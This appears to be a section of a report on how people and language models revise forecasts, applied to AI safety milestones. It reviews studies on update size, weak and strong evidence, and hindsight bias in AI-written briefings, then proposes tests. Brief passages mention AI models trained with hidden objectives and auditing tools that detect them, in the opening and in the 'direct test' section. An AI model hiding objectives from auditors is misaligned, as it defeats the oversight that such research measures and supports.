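The grades cover capability much better than safety. A reader of the first grading objected that benchmark scores and revenue can be measured in numbers, while claims that an AI system is "aligned" can't be graded until something goes wrong. Forecasters could grade progress on safeguards the same way if developers regularly published results from tests with known answers, such as the share of planted objectives that independent auditors find.

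## How well people and language models revise their forecasts

A good forecasting score doesn't show that a forecaster revises well, because someone who starts close to the right answer barely needs to revise. Researchers have therefore studied revision separately, first in people and more recently in language models. Most of their questions resolve within months, so applying the results to AI safety milestones requires care.

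### Small and frequent updates

Some of the best evidence on people comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of its forecasters, who worked alone on 481 questions, mostly about world politics. Half the questions lasted 81 days or less. On average, forecasters updated their initial forecast once per question and moved it by 20 percentage points.

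For each person, the researchers measured updating habits on a random half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The table divides people at the median update size and the median number of updates. The original Brier scores ran from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used earlier, on which a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25.

| Updating habit | Forecasters | Brier score |
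|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.216 |

Small updates mostly reflect accuracy rather than cause it. People who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecast on a question, so they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller or larger updates. Shrinking the updates made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores about 0.3% better.

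The project's training experiment complicates this a little. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10% and made updates 12% smaller. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller updates, with a 95% interval from 9 to 55%. But the researchers randomised only the training, so the smaller updates may not have caused any of the gain. If learning about base rates improved people's first forecasts, they would have been more accurate and also made smaller updates. Atanasov and colleagues warn that telling forecasters to make small updates would not by itself help.

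Frequent updating is a more plausible cause of accuracy. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no more accurate than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They also followed more links to news. However, they chose how often to update, so their accuracy may instead have come from being more diligent or better informed. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, and the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker among them, which suggests that extra updates eventually stop helping.

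About 65% of forecasters in the study would have had better final scores with larger updates, which suggests they underreacted. But by Augenblick and Rabin's test of total movement, forecasters moved too much on average, except those who made small updates. Both can be true, because someone who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and then to 60% has moved 50 percentage points in total but is still too low if the evidence justified 75%.

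### Weak and strong evidence

People may revise their estimates too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) predicted this pattern from the idea that people know which way evidence should move them but not how far. They found it in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets.

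To see how this could affect a milestone forecast, suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and can't judge the strength of evidence well, so they treat every likelihood ratio as lying halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between its true value and a typical value of 2. A weak result with a true ratio of 1.125 would move them to 39% instead of about 33%. A very strong result with a ratio of 20 would move them to 73% instead of 90%. Five independent results with ratios of 1.3 would together move them to 82% instead of 61%.

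People can also make the opposite mistake with several weak signals. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* presents a theoretical model of people who don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of having already appeared, and two independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 10. One warning raises the probability to about 9%, and both raise it to 50%. A person who considers each warning on its own and averages the two results will stay at 9%. That error would be especially harmful for hazard milestones, where people hope to act on early warnings.

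Surveys of economic and financial forecasters, summarised by Bastianello and Imas (2025) in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, also show more overreaction at long horizons, but more underreaction when the quantity being forecast changes persistently. AI forecasts could therefore err in either direction, because milestones are often distant but gains in capability usually last. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers an explanation for such mixed results. People adjust too little for each feature of the evidence they overlook, and overlooking several at once can break the usual pattern of responses to weak and strong signals. These studies therefore don't justify a general correction, such as doubling or halving every update to an AI forecast.

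### Language models and the news

Researchers can test language models in a way they can't test people, because a language model can answer the same question with and without a piece of news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. Six open models each gave a forecast dated to when the question opened, then another that took the news into account. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast rather than with the outcome, because a forecaster can respond sensibly to news about an event that then fails to happen.

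The language models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21 to 35% of cases, while choosing among the three at random would match about a third of the time. Their changes were also too small. The main results hardly support the statement in Yuan and colleagues' abstract that language models often get the direction right. The models did better when the researchers asked only for the direction, and the two larger reasoning models then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. Giving those two models all the earlier news as well as the latest item made them slightly worse on both versions of the test.

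The main test was probably too harsh. The models had to choose from a ten-point scale, while the crowd's forecast could move by a single percentage point, and the researchers counted even tiny moves. A model that correctly judged the news to be minor might have had no suitable number to move to. The researchers also had to guess which news had moved the crowd, by matching articles to forecasters' comments.

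The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open model of 2026, has 1.6 trillion. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how today's best AI systems revise their forecasts.

### Consistency without new evidence

If no new evidence arrives, a coherent forecaster's probabilities should not drift. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a version of this requirement, known as the martingale property, in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers visible, and read the probabilities directly from the model's calculations instead of asking for them. On average, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

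Probabilities that settled were not necessarily accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, the larger model was right 78% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, but only 50% of the time when they used a long run of repeated answers. When they first showed it five independently generated answers, the drift decreased and accuracy returned to 78%. Extra training could also reduce the drift, but it did not consistently make the probabilities more accurate.

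None of these questions concerned the future, and the models received no new evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would revise a milestone forecast coherently after, say, a new METR measurement. Researchers could test that by giving separate copies of a model different imagined results. Suppose a model assigns the auditing milestone a 30% chance and the small trial a 32% chance of success. Copies given a successful trial result then assign the milestone 56%, and copies given a failed one assign it 25%. Weighted by the trial's chances of success and failure, these forecasts average about 35%, which is inconsistent with the original 30%. Researchers could run this test without waiting for the milestone, but it only checks consistency, so a model that passes could still make badly wrong forecasts.

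### Revising during research

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the forecasts of an AI system, DeepForecaster, as it researches real questions. The system searches the web and periodically writes a "belief state" containing its current probabilities, its evidence and what it still needs to check. It then clears the rest of its working context and continues. The researchers trained two versions, using the learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. Another AI model rewarded both versions for the quality of their research, without access to the questions' outcomes.

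The table compares the average Brier scores of the first and last belief states. ForecastBench is a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, and Polymarket is a prediction market.

| Version | Questions | First belief state | Last belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 229 from ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO | 126 from Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO | 229 from ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 |
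| GRPO | 126 from Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Research usually helped, but the GRPO version became more confident on ForecastBench without becoming more accurate. The average probability it gave to the answer it considered more likely rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, a rise of that size should improve the Brier score by roughly 0.02, but the GRPO version's score worsened by 0.007. That small decline may be chance, but the score still showed no improvement to justify the extra confidence.

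One of the system's best revisions came from reading the question more carefully. The PPO version gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week, because it had found a high of $189.33. It eventually lowered its forecast to 45% after finding that prices from before the Polymarket market opened did not count. The price did not reach the target in time. Forecasters of AI milestones can make the same mistake by counting an impressive result that doesn't meet the criteria.

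The system also looked up Polymarket's own price for this question, as it did in the other case Chai and colleagues describe, so some of its improvement may have come from copying the market price. Polymarket's prices at the submission deadline scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions, better than any AI system in the comparison. Many safeguard milestones have no prediction market for a system to copy.

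### Allowing for the starting forecast

Someone who initially gives the correct answer a 90% probability can improve by only 10 percentage points, while someone who starts at 50% can improve by 50. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, argue that comparisons of updating must account for this difference. They gave seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, four increasingly detailed briefings on each of 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, starting with no information. They measured the slope, the average gain per step in the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

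If a forecast never moves away from the truth, the slope over these four levels has a ceiling:

slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the correct answer)

A forecaster who starts at 50% can therefore have a slope of up to 20 points per step, but one who starts at 90% can have a slope of at most 4. Ranking forecasters by slope alone could put the one who started out most wrong in first place. This may also help explain why the best human forecasters made small updates.

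When Jenkins and Cardei controlled for the accuracy of the starting forecast, the association between movement towards the truth partway through and the final Brier score became about three times as strong. This is partly to be expected, because when two forecasts start in the same place, the one that has moved closer to the truth by the third briefing will usually still be closer at the fourth. They therefore call the result a predictive association and do not claim to have isolated updating skill.

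Their more practical finding is that forecasts improved more when the AI model that wrote the briefings knew the outcomes, even though it was instructed not to reveal them. The average probability on the correct answer rose from 52% to 69% in that version of the experiment, but only from 52% to 57% when the writer did not know the outcomes. An audit had found explicit leaks in less than 2% of cases, so the writer with hindsight may have favoured evidence that supported the correct answer without stating it. Alternatively, the writer without hindsight may have found weaker evidence. Either way, the size of the updates depended heavily on which writer chose the evidence.

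Final Brier scores also depended far more on the question than on the language model. Differences between questions accounted for about 85% of the variation, and differences between the seven models for 0.5%. These shares are rough, since there were only 40 questions and seven models, but they are a reason not to judge forecasters by their revisions on one or two famous milestones.

### What carries over to AI safety milestones

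The limit on how far a good forecast can improve applies at any timescale. If OpenAI's announcement about Astra barely changed a forecaster's estimate, only their earlier forecasts can show whether they were slow to react or had expected it. The hindsight problem also applies to AI milestones, and may be worse for them. Anyone who now assembles the news of 2025 to test forecasters knows which trends continued, and may leave out reports that made a slowdown look plausible at the time.

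The benefit of frequent updates depends on the type of question. In the tournament, the typical forecaster updated only once in about three months, while elections, wars and negotiations were producing relevant news. The chance of a milestone in 2035 may not change much in an ordinary week, and much of the news repeats what forecasters already know, so more frequent revisions could add noise or count the same evidence twice. Forecasters of distant milestones still need regular reviews, but the tournament gives them little reason to change their estimates each time.

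Small updates are an even less reliable sign of skill for distant milestones. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using people's updating habits to identify good forecasters when outcomes are far away, such as for disruptive technologies. In the tournament, though, small updates were a good sign because they usually followed good first forecasts. Forecasters could often base their first forecasts on how often similar events had happened, but for AGI, Davidson found that reasonable comparisons give very different starting rates. A forecaster who starts with a rate that is far too low should make large updates when strong evidence arrives, so small updates would be a sign of stubbornness.

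Unlike people forecasting a milestone for 2040, tournament participants could also see their scores and rankings throughout each season. When the wording of a milestone is disputed, a forecaster who seems to be refusing to update may be reading the resolution criteria differently.

The Metaculus crowd's accuracy on past questions makes it a reasonable guide to how far news should move a short-term forecast, but it is a less useful standard for milestones. Its estimates for AGI moved by decades within a few years, so a language model that imitated each of those moves might only have reproduced the crowd's mistakes.

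### A direct test

Researchers could test how well forecasters revise estimates about safeguards, without waiting for a real milestone, by creating cases where the researchers know the truth. Suppose they train 1,000 small AI models with a hidden objective and 1,000 without one, and an auditing tool flags 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, so that a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Forecasters who know these results and are told that a new test model has a 30% chance of hiding an objective should raise their estimate to about 56% if the tool flags it. An average estimate of 45% would be an underreaction, and 70% would be an overreaction. With only 100 models in each group, sampling error would leave the right answer anywhere from about 46% to 66%, too wide a range to detect either mistake reliably.

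Such a test would measure how people use evidence of known strength. Forecasters of real milestones also have to judge how strong the evidence is, so researchers would need a second test with questions about AI capabilities and safeguards that resolve within a year or two. They would have to set the criteria for resolving the questions beforehand, name an independent judge for disputes and record everyone's starting forecast. People who don't know the outcomes should choose the evidence. To find out whether frequent review improves accuracy, the researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to review their forecasts every month and others every six months.

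The second test would need hundreds of questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of how well someone reasoned. Chai and colleagues found that, in 150 research runs by leading AI systems on 30 questions, runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Because outcomes in AI tend to share causes, researchers running the test should include questions about safeguards, regulation and business as well as benchmark scores, and analyse related questions together.

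If a language model was trained after a milestone, its training data may include the outcome. Researchers can tell the model to ignore later events, but they can't be sure that it does. It is safer to record a model's forecasts before the questions resolve, and to keep the same version available so that later revisions don't come from switching to a newer model.
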